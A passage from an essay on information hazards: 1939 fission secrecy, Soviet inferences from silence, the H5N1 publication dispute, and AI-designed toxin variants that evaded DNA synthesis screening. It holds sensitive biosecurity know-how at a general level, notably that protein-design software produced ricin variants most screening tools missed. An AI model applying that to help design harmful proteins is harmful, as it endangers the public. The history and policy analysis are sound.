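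In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them. If each split, or fission, released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow. He asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University in New York to keep such work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the same question, to say that he might cable a proposal for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about his own experiments and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French team published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

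The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and Szilard had just persuaded Fermi to delay their papers. Fermi now thought they had nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction could sustain itself.

On 31 March a friend of Szilard's, Victor Weisskopf, cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and an American group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr went along with the plan although he doubted it could work. Only the French had not yet agreed.

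Joliot-Curie refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team also had practical objections. The request seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and the French could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to such an unusual pact. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of the private papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists already understood why chain reactions mattered. An American news release had wrongly reported that a team in Washington had got the French team's first result before them, which made it look as if the secret was already out.

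On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5. The Columbia group's estimate of about two had made a chain reaction look barely possible, but the French overestimate convinced many physicists that one was a real prospect. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off government-backed research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

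It is less clear how long silence would have delayed them. Two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Lev Rusinov, reached a similar neutron count only days after the French, according to doc.surf's *Soviet atomic bomb project*. Analysts at the RAND Corporation concluded that Soviet nuclear physics was as advanced in 1939 and 1940 as any in the world, according to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*. The press was also spreading the idea. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* quotes a New York Times headline from 30 April, about how a bit of uranium could wreck New York, as an example of the coverage that worried Szilard.

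The lead time was therefore probably short. But physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission anyway after war broke out in September, so Szilard's pact needed to hold for only about five months. Even so, it would have had to keep German physicists from doing an experiment that at least three other groups did that spring.

### American censorship and the graphite figure

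American physicists went on publishing after the war began. Szilard and Albert Einstein had prompted the government to set up a uranium committee, but the committee left secrecy to the scientists. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. In May 1940 he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper on how a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would probably be fissionable. The element was plutonium, which the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb. In June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step of the same process.

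Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already writing to journal editors to propose that authors submit fission papers to a committee of physicists. The committee would approve harmless papers for publication and circulate sensitive ones among a limited number of researchers. It would eventually publish the sensitive papers with their original dates, so nobody would lose credit for a discovery. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement. The German conquest of France had changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

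A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite might work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but Columbia's George Pegram eventually persuaded him to withhold it. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured a much higher absorption. Germany gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce.

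Weart suggests that if physicists had published Fermi's figure instead of withholding it, the course of the war might conceivably have changed. *Piles of piles* (2020) also holds that Bothe's error forced the German programme to depend on heavy water from Norway, a supply that Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, based on the original German reports. Bothe tested the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity, but it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, than any graphite Fermi considered. He put carbon's neutron absorption at 7.5 millibarns, give or take 1, and a colleague had calculated that a reactor could work only up to 7.8. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, reported the boron within months. In February 1942, German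 Army reviewers acknowledged the impurity but still rejected graphite because they considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce.

Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material for graphite, in January 1940, and its steel industry was desperately short of coke of any kind. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too, but succeeded after they found an unusually pure coke from Pennsylvania and used the highest wartime priority to take over the largest manufacturer's production.

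Fermi's secret value was 3.0 millibarns, the same as a theoretical prediction made in 1939 by Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme. If Fermi had published it, the Germans would have had a reason to suspect Bothe's sample sooner. But they would still have needed pure graphite, and Germany could not spare the coke to make it. Park and colleagues therefore make a good case that secrecy about the figure hindered Germany less than Weart supposed. Secrecy also affected friendly countries. Weart notes that British physicists, following French refugees who favoured heavy water, also regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

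### What silence told Moscow

In 1940 Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. They reported this important result in an American journal. In early 1942 Flerov, by then serving in the Soviet air force, looked through foreign journals for reactions to it. He found none and noticed that the leading Western fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

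Igor Golovin, who later joined the Soviet project, called the lack of any American response "one of the foundations which convinced the Soviets" that America was building a bomb. The American weapons scientist Herbert York recorded the remark in a book quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, an antiquarian bookseller. Breit's committee had kept the contents of the papers secret, but the scientists who wrote them were famous, and their sudden silence was easy to notice.

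Soviet leaders had more explicit evidence by then. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists, known as MAUD, reported that a bomb was feasible within a few years, and a Soviet spy passed the report to Moscow that October. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains that nothing happened because German troops were approaching the capital and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. The material from his British spies seemed too good. The silence of the journals may have been more trustworthy evidence than a stolen report, because a foreign government could forge a document far more easily than it could stop a whole profession from publishing.

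The effect of Flerov's letter is uncertain. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942. Holloway links the order to intelligence about German work, while Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, emphasise secret reports about British and American efforts. Either could explain the order without the letter. Golovin's remark is also a recollection, and he gave the silence as only one of several reasons. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the project, doubted that it could produce anything in time for the war.

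The case still shows that a break in routine can reveal a secret. If an AI developer has published biological test scores for every earlier model and omits them for the newest one, its rivals can infer, much as Flerov did, that it is hiding something. A developer can reduce this problem by deciding what it will withhold before it has anything to hide, because rivals learn nothing from the absence of scores it never publishes.

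### What Hiroshima added

The Soviet project was still small in 1945. In May, Beria and Kurchatov asked for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority. He later told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people.

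Stalin had known a great deal before Hiroshima, which makes this weaker evidence for the value of the feasibility signal than it appears. Kurchatov read the MAUD report in late 1942 and told the government that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. Spies also reported that the Americans planned to test a plutonium bomb in July 1945. Hiroshima then proved that the weapon worked, that it was even more destructive than Soviet officials had expected, and that the United States was willing to use it. Stalin feared that the Americans would use their monopoly to shape the post-war settlement. He might have been less impressed by the same demonstration from a country he did not regard as a threat.

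The German reaction separates the two effects more clearly, because Germany had already lost the war. British officers secretly recorded captured German physicists as they heard the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg first dismissed the report as the work of some dilettante and accepted it only after a later broadcast. He was still unclear about how much material a bomb needed. Germany had first-rate physicists, yet these men learned that a bomb was practical only from the news of Hiroshima. Historians still dispute whether they had failed to work it out or had never tried very hard.

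Stalin also received something close to a direct disclosure. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told him that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive power, but did not say that it was atomic. Truman's advisers had recommended telling Stalin more, including that the Americans knew about the Soviet project and wanted to discuss how to handle the bomb after the war. Holloway thinks that such a statement might have made the bomb less damaging to relations between the two countries. He does not think it would have stopped Stalin from building one, and concedes that Stalin might have taken it as a threat. Telling Stalin that an atomic bomb was possible would have revealed little, because he already had that information from spies.

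Six days after Hiroshima, the American government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Smyth wrote in the preface that secrecy had affected both its detail and its emphasis. Smyth and the censors tried to confine the report to what competent scientists already knew or could easily work out, but it also spared outsiders the effort of identifying which parts mattered. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, physicists outside the project who wrote a book on the subject in early 1946 maintained that any physicist could have derived the book's contents from Smyth's report and the open literature.

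The first version of the report had a sentence about a problem that had nearly stopped the American plutonium reactors from running. The later Princeton University Press edition left it out. The Soviet translators worked mainly from the Princeton text, yet the sentence appears word for word in the Russian edition. The American analyst Arnold Kramish concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had examined the report in great detail. Deleting the sentence had shown anyone who compared the two versions that it was important.

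### What the Soviet bomb owed to spies and industry

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American experts had expected one no earlier than 1953, according to the historian Houghton. People often take the early date as proof of how much the Soviets gained from spies, and they did gain a lot. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave them information about plutonium that they could not have measured themselves, since they had none. He also described the design of the American plutonium bomb in detail. Kurchatov and his chief designer, Yulii Khariton, were under pressure to finish quickly, so they chose to copy it.

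*Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* makes one of the strongest claims for espionage, crediting the questioning of Niels Bohr in November 1945 with supplying the missing information for the bomb. That is hard to reconcile with Holloway's account, in which Fuchs had already given the Soviets a detailed description of the weapon. Holloway also argues that Soviet physicists were good enough to have built a bomb without spies, though more slowly. In 1941 two of them had worked out that a bomb would need kilograms of fissionable material rather than tons. They started from a paper on the subject that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published openly after wondering whether he should. Peierls and a colleague used the same paper to reach the conclusion that led to the MAUD committee.

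Even with reports from its spies and the evidence of Hiroshima, the Soviet government did not know in August 1945 where it would find enough uranium. That December, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviets found large deposits in their zone of Germany in 1946, and in 1951 about half of the 600,000 people in the Soviet project were looking for uranium or mining it. Khariton recalled that a hidden stock of 100 tons of uranium oxide, which he had helped to find in Germany after its surrender, saved about a year on the first experimental reactor. Kurchatov had promised a bomb by 1947, but the project finished late after trouble with a plutonium reactor delayed it by a year.

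Before the war ended, researchers at the University of Chicago warned officials that the ideas behind the bomb could not be kept secret and that many countries could build one if they had fissionable material, according to the CERN Courier. Hiroshima affected how much the Soviet government was willing to spend, and espionage helped its scientists make fewer mistakes. Unlike Stalin in 1945, an AI company that hears of a rival's finding may already have the chips, data and staff it needs, so it could get results much sooner.

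### The hydrogen bomb as a second test

The history of the hydrogen bomb shows more clearly that a signal alone can prompt a rival programme. Soviet physicists recommended work on one in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing because he was occupied with the first atomic test. At the end of January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop the weapon, although the Americans did not yet have a design that would work. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, telling Stalin that the enemy seemed likely to have a powerful new weapon, and Stalin signed them before the end of February.

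Demonstrations had an effect only when the other side understood them. When the United States tested a powerful hydrogen device in November 1952, Soviet officials were unsure what it was or how large the explosion had been, so they paid it little attention. They set up flights to collect radioactive debris, and after further American tests in spring 1954 they could tell that the explosions were thermonuclear. Soviet scientists then looked for a better design, found one and tested it in November 1955. Holloway finds no sign that they got the idea from spies or from analysing the debris. Kurchatov and his colleagues told their leaders that they thought the Americans had the same idea, because the American explosions were so large, but that they did not know.

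In this case a demonstration probably helped a rival succeed without giving it the method. The Soviets were a close rival, with excellent scientists and years of work on the problem. A country without those could not have used the same knowledge. The case also illustrates Bostrom's argument that a country confident of staying ahead in fission bombs may be unwise to hurry towards the fusion bomb, because its discoveries eventually reach its enemies and both sides end up with more destructive weapons.

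### Biological weapons and the enemy's fears

Rival governments had scientists who understood the basic idea of the atomic bomb, but some groups may take up biological weapons only because their enemies seem afraid of them. The best-known evidence is a 1999 message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior al-Qaeda leader, which a journalist later recovered from a computer in Kabul. Al-Zawahiri told a colleague that al-Qaeda became aware of biological weapons only when its enemies drew attention to them by "repeatedly expressing concerns that they can be produced simply" (quoted in Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024, *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*).

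This is close to a pure attention hazard. Biological weapons were already public knowledge in 1999, but American officials and commentators had suggested that a small group could acquire them and that the United States was worried about them. Lewis and colleagues describe a similar effect on a government. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war, and Japan took the ban as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful. It then developed biological weapons and used them in the Second World War.

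Bakerlee and Alexanian use an invented example to show why drawing attention to a weapon early might matter. In it, one weapon design accounts for 5 per cent of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and other people will discover and discuss it in ten years if nobody mentions it now. Publicising it today extends the period of danger from 20 years to 30. If risk rises in proportion to time, this adds 2.5 percentage points to the total. On the same assumptions, a design that others would discover in six months adds less than 0.1 points. The example leaves out anything defenders might do with the extra time.

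### American deception and the Soviet programmes

The other commonly cited evidence concerns deliberately false claims. In a book published in 2000, the journalist David Wise described a long Cold War operation in which the FBI and the US Army used an American sergeant as a double agent. The sergeant passed documents on nerve gas, some of them genuine, to Soviet military intelligence. The documents were meant to suggest that the United States had succeeded with a nerve agent that its chemists had been unable to make usable. The Americans hoped that the Soviets would waste money trying to match it. Wise raised the possibility that the deception instead encouraged Soviet research into more dangerous agents.

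Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, made a similar argument about biological weapons in the same year. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. According to Garthoff, double agents then told the Soviets it was continuing in secret. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own programme, even though it had signed the treaty banning such weapons. Garthoff thought the false reports might have contributed to the decision to expand.

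The evidence that these operations took place is much better than the evidence of their effects. Wise and Garthoff inferred the effect largely from the timing and from what the Americans wanted Soviet officials to believe, and did not have Soviet records showing why the leadership acted. The Soviet biological programme dated from the 1920s, so the deception cannot have started it. Soviet officials might well have distrusted Nixon's announcement even without the double agents. At most, the operations probably made a suspicious government more confident in a belief it was already inclined to hold.

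### How much the anecdotes prove

People remember these stories because a warning or a rumour seems to have backfired. They are much less likely to record cases where a hostile group ignored an alarm, or where an alarm led to better defences. Al-Zawahiri's message is also just one leader's account to a colleague, and it may leave out other reasons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had already tried to make biological weapons by the mid-1990s, so a violent group could find the idea elsewhere.

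Al-Qaeda was interested in biological weapons, but it is not known to have produced a working one before the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 disrupted its efforts. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in an online essay on biological information hazards, note that a lack of technical knowledge has historically held back weapons programmes, particularly those of terrorists and poorly funded states. The al-Qaeda case is therefore weak evidence that careless talk leads to attacks. It is less reassuring about AI, because developers worry that a model could supply some of the missing knowledge. A group that heard about such a model, and could get access to one, might then have the means to act on its interest.

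The cases support a narrower conclusion, that inaccurate claims can also attract interest in a weapon. The French physicists counted too many neutrons, Truman announced a weapon that nobody knew how to build, and al-Zawahiri heard that biological weapons were simple to produce. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard excludes these cases because it covers only true information, but a developer deciding what to tell a rival has to consider them. A developer that has only failed to rule out a capability can say so plainly, though a rival government may still believe the worst, as Soviet officials probably did when Nixon gave up biological weapons.

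## The H5N1 ferret experiments and the dispute over publishing them

In 1940 Breit's committee kept fission papers out of print and passed them privately to the physicists who needed them. An American advisory board proposed a similar arrangement for two bird flu papers in December 2011 but abandoned it within four months. The press had reported the main result before the board began its review, so the board could only try to restrict access to the methods.

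### Two laboratories reach the same result

The H5N1 strain of avian influenza killed many birds and occasionally infected people, probably through direct contact with birds. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal, according to figures quoted in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. The virus did not spread steadily from person to person. Scientists worried that it might evolve to do so, but nobody knew whether it could.

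In 2011 two virologists separately found that modified H5N1 could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study how influenza spreads among people. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, did a different type of experiment and sent his paper to *Nature*. The American government had funded both. Because the two groups were at nearly the same stage, each would soon have made the finding even if the other had kept it secret.

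Fouchier presented his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that he called it "very bad news" and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Scientific American and New Scientist then reported the result. *H5N1*, an online timeline of the affair, shows that both reports appeared before the National Institutes of Health, the American agency that funded the work, asked for a security review. By then, anyone who read the news could learn that H5N1 could be made to spread between mammals.

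### The advice to leave out the methods

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the American government on biological research open to misuse, conducted the review. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the benefits for science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. Butler and Ledford (2012) reported in *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board also feared full publication would prompt more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely.

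The board wanted the world to know the result. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explained that the experiments had resolved uncertainty about whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which governments needed to know to prepare for a pandemic. The board therefore accepted that the warning would also reveal that such a virus could be made, and tried to withhold only the details that would help someone make it. Authorised researchers would still receive the full details under the plan, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

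The board had no legal power over the journals, as Epstein points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). But the American government endorsed the board's advice and forwarded it to the researchers and editors, according to *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012).

In January 2012 Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led the two studies, joined 37 colleagues in announcing a 60-day pause in experiments that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They defended the research as safe and important, but said they wanted to allow time for public debate. They later extended the pause, which lasted a year in all.

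Szilard could not get rival physicists to keep quiet for even a few months in 1939. The virologists may have found it easier to agree because their pause applied only to future experiments, so nobody had to give up credit for a finished discovery. The pause is limited evidence that a warning makes competitors more careful, because the signatories already knew about the danger and were responding to the public outcry.

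### The reversal

In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a technical meeting on the two studies. The authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings, and the organisation advised full publication. The authors then revised their papers, and the American government asked the board to review them again.

The board met on 29 and 30 March. Its members read the new versions, questioned the authors and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The American health secretary accepted the recommendations in April, and both papers appeared later that year.

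The members disagreed about what the data in Fouchier's paper showed. The majority thought the mutations he described did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They concluded that the paper would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term. The minority thought the modified viruses did spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain, which often killed the people it infected. They considered the paper "immediately and directly enabling".

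Even the majority limited what the paper could contain. The board said Fouchier should leave out any further information he had that would allow someone to build a virus with both properties. The paper the journal published in full was therefore a revised version that most members considered less dangerous than the one they had reviewed in 2011.

In an interview for Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka instead emphasized the public-health implications. He believed the board understood them better once the authors explained how little the circulating viruses would need to change. If only a small change is needed, the finding is more alarming, but health officials also have a stronger reason to want the details.

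### Why nobody could share the methods privately

The December 2011 plan depended on a system for giving the methods to people with a legitimate need, and no such system existed. Somebody would have had to decide which researchers and health officials qualified, check their identities, send them the material securely and set rules about what they could pass on to colleagues. In March all the board's members, including the six who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, agreed that such a system was critically needed. Researchers later made managed access work for a study of AI-designed proteins and DNA screening.

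The law was also poorly suited to the case. NSABB mentioned that many of the unresolved questions were legal but did not go through them. Lewis and colleagues write that since 1985 American policy has been to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and that exceptions usually depend on security classification or export controls. Classification would have made it difficult to share the methods with foreign health officials, who were among those most likely to need them. The Dutch government tried to use export controls on Fouchier's work. Scientific American reported that export controls could still have affected publication after the board changed its mind.

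Breit's committee had an easier task, because it dealt mostly with physicists in one country, many of whom knew one another. H5N1 was established in several parts of the world, and officials there would have needed the information to prepare for outbreaks. Each additional recipient would have made a leak more likely, but leaving a country out could have damaged cooperation. The board's majority worried that other governments would think the United States was withholding information that could protect their people.

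These problems would have taken time to solve even if the result had still been secret. Because it was already public, governments knew during the delay that the virus could be made, but many of the people responsible for monitoring it lacked the details. An AI developer would face similar pressure if news of a threshold finding leaked before it had agreed with other companies who could receive the tests and on what terms.

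### Whether the result was itself the hazard

Supporters of publication argued that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for. The board's majority thought the information might help laboratories assess circulating strains, detect worrying viruses in birds and other animals, and decide which vaccines to develop or stockpile. Lewis and colleagues add that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural strains, though no single strain had all of them. This suggested that H5N1 might already be evolving towards airborne spread. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed at least 50 million people with a fatality rate of about 2.5 per cent, so an airborne H5N1 strain could have been catastrophic even if its fatality rate were only a modest fraction of the one recorded for H5N1.

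A redacted paper would have provided few of these benefits. A laboratory can't search for a mutation that nobody has described to it. The result alone could persuade a government to spend more on vaccines, but the details useful for surveillance were largely the same ones that would help someone make the virus.

The six dissenters doubted that the benefits would arrive soon. A virus in nature might evolve differently from one in a laboratory, so focusing on Fouchier's mutations could distract people from more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. These were strong objections to the claim that publication would protect people immediately, but weaker ones to the claim that it would improve surveillance over the longer term. The majority itself acknowledged that researchers still had to test whether the data would help.

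Some opponents thought Fouchier and Kawaoka should never have done the experiments. In their view, showing that the virus could exist had already created a danger, and it was too late to argue about redaction. NSABB gave this view some support by observing that both studies used well-known techniques and that other laboratories were likely to consider similar work. A skilled team that had doubted whether such a virus was possible now had a reason to try making one, and could probably have worked out at least some of the redacted steps.

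Redaction would have given more protection against people who could follow a detailed account but not produce one. How much protection it gave would have depended on which piece of information was hardest to find, and Lewis and colleagues regard that piece as the most hazardous. It may be the elicitation method for an AI company with a model similar to the sender's, but for a government that has never thought of using a language model in this way, it may be the fact that the model can help at all.

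The argument over publication was also an attention hazard. Fouchier's description of his virus had attracted attention before the review, and months of dispute about the missing methods gave people more reason to look for them. Lewis and colleagues warn that such public disputes can reward researchers who want notoriety.

Scientists disagreed about how deadly H5N1 was. About 59 per cent of people with confirmed infections had died, but the virologist Peter Palese argued that this figure was too high because it left out people with few or no symptoms. Michael Osterholm and Nicholas Kelley replied that the available blood surveys were consistent with a fatality rate of 30 to 80 per cent. A much lower rate would have weakened the case for withholding the research, because the modified virus would have been less useful as a weapon, and also the case for publishing it, because the natural virus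 would have been less urgent to monitor.

### Giving the details to selected recipients

Lewis and colleagues use the dispute to argue against treating disclosure as a choice between openness and secrecy. They recommend disclosing hazardous information in the way that most disadvantages plausible bad actors relative to people working on protection. Researchers can verify who is asking for the information, avoid pointing out how others might misuse a result, or leave out practical know-how that papers seldom contain anyway. These measures have drawbacks, and they may become less effective as scientific knowledge and tools become easier to use.

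H5N1 is a difficult case for this approach because disclosing more helps someone who wants to spread the virus deliberately, while disclosing less makes it harder to detect a natural strain that is becoming dangerous. Lewis and colleagues treat nature as a kind of bad actor for this purpose. Giving the details only to surveillance laboratories could have reduced the conflict, provided those laboratories kept them secure.

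Choosing recipients is harder when they are rivals. A public-health laboratory usually wants the methods for defence, whereas a competing AI company might use the same information to protect its model and to improve it. Verifying the company's identity would not show how it intended to use the information. The developer would also need an agreement about use, or it could share only information that helps mainly with protection.

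Lewis and colleagues also advise researchers to identify likely hazards before they start work. Fouchier and Kawaoka set out to learn whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, so it was foreseeable that a positive result would be sensitive. The board had recommended in 2007 that the government set up a review process for research that could be misused, but the government still had no general policy when the papers arrived. AI developers have a similar opportunity to identify hazards early, because they choose their thresholds and tests in advance.

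### What secrecy costs science

Secrecy can protect a mistaken claim from criticism, as it did for a time in the botulinum case. The H5N1 case is similar in some ways, though less clear. The public first heard that Fouchier had made one of the most dangerous viruses possible. After the researchers clarified their work and presented more data, most of the board concluded that the mutations did not appear to make the virus both airborne and highly lethal.

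If the board had withheld the methods indefinitely, outside scientists would have found it much harder to judge who was right. But the authors presented the additional data at a closed meeting before publication, so the case also shows that a limited group can improve on a first assessment without releasing everything. The group has to include people who are willing and able to challenge the claim. Even then, its members may disagree, as they did in the 12-to-6 vote.

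Secrecy also makes it harder to decide how much to spend on defence. Buying $500 respirators for 1 per cent of the world's population, about 80 million people, would cost $40 billion before storage and replacement. If biosecurity experts proposed this but could not explain the threat in detail, officials would have to take their word that ordinary masks would not be enough. Junior researchers have a similar problem when they must defer to senior colleagues whose reasons they cannot examine.

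A researcher or company can also use security as an excuse to keep useful information from competitors. Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary on the botulinum case in which the microbiologist Paul Keim called it unethical to impede rival researchers for personal, professional or commercial reasons. An AI developer may sincerely believe it is withholding a dangerous result to protect everyone, but withholding the result can also preserve its lead. An independent reviewer with access to the evidence could help distinguish the two motives.

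None of this shows that researchers should publish every dangerous method. An attacker could use a method long before other scientists finish checking it, and nobody can withdraw it once it is published. The case for openness is stronger when the claim is uncertain and many people could help test or counter the danger, and weaker when a few qualified reviewers can check the evidence and the method would help many potential attackers.

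### What American policy has become

The American government's main response to the dispute was to review dangerous research before funding it. On 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review, the government issued a policy covering 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect. The policy would have applied to the H5N1 studies. In February 2013 the health department added stricter criteria for work that might make H5N1 transmissible between mammals.

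As Epstein explains, one criterion required that researchers expect to share their results broadly, so a project that had to keep its findings secret could not qualify. Another required that the virus could arise naturally. In its 2017 guidance, the White House changed the sharing requirement to "responsibly communicated", which allowed for cases where sharing results widely would increase the risk of misuse.

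Accidents at federal laboratories led the government to pause funding in 2014 for some experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. The health department ended its part of the pause in December 2017 and introduced a new review process, which assessed only four proposals in the next seven years. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions conducted research that might create the kind of pathogens the process covers. Some respondents may have misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. Epstein still finds the gap between the survey results and the number of reviews troubling, because it could also mean that most of the research escaped review.

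The current policy is much stricter. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain effects, such as making a biological agent more transmissible. An independent body must review proposals that might fall into this category. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He is a longstanding critic of such work, but his reading fits the policy's wording.

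Infectious-disease experts have objected that the restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The policy is due to take effect in mid-November 2026. It does not ban privately funded research (a ban would require new legislation), and it generally permits purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents. A group of government agencies will monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

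The policy gives less guidance on handling a dangerous result once someone has it. It lists information hazards among the possible harms of research, and its risk plans can require scientists to alert a journal before they submit a paper. Journals "should consider" special review procedures. The policy does not create the system for sharing sensitive methods with selected researchers that the board urged the government in 2012 to develop.

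## AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

A system for giving sensitive biological methods to selected researchers came into use in October 2025. Microsoft set it up with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, for a study of how AI-designed proteins could get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. By then the researchers had privately warned DNA companies and helped to fix the problem. These companies competed with one another but not with Microsoft, so this was an easier test than one AI developer warning another.

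### What the screening tools missed

A scientist who wants to study a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company. Many of these companies check who the customer is and use software to screen orders for sequences linked to toxins or pathogens. These checks matter because a harmful protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until someone makes it.

In autumn 2023, while preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available protein-design software could produce new versions of a toxin that DNA screening tools would not recognise. They started with ricin and generated thousands of variants on a computer. Nearly all of them passed the screening. Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes one of the tools, ran 10,000 variants through it and it flagged almost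 none, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

The team then widened the test to 72 proteins, so that a fix would work for more than ricin. The researchers said on a Microsoft Research podcast that 62 were toxins, most of them well known to export-control authorities, and 10 came from viruses. There were more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The test covered four screening tools.

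Nobody made any of the variants in a laboratory. The researchers used computer predictions to pick out those most likely to work like the original protein, and judged the tools mainly on these. Before the fix, the tools varied considerably in how many they flagged, and in some cases flagged almost none. After it, they flagged on average about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work, according to a paper by Wittmann, Horvitz and others published in *Science* in October 2025.

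It is still unclear how dangerous the gap was. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins as stand-ins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence that current design software may not be good enough to make proteins that both work and escape the updated tools. The warning therefore resembled an AI developer's statement that it can't rule out a capability. The companies could still act on the warning, because a better filter was worth having even if most of the variants would have been harmless.

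### Who heard about it, and when

Microsoft first approached two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT). According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz and Wittmann worked directly with the suppliers' chief executives and chief scientists. The Tech reports that four companies were involved at this stage, including one that used BBN's software.

They also showed the first paper to a few trusted people in government. Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, brought a copy to the workshop and told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this." A White House biosecurity official called the result the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In cybersecurity, a zero day is a flaw that defenders do not know about, so they have had no days to fix it.

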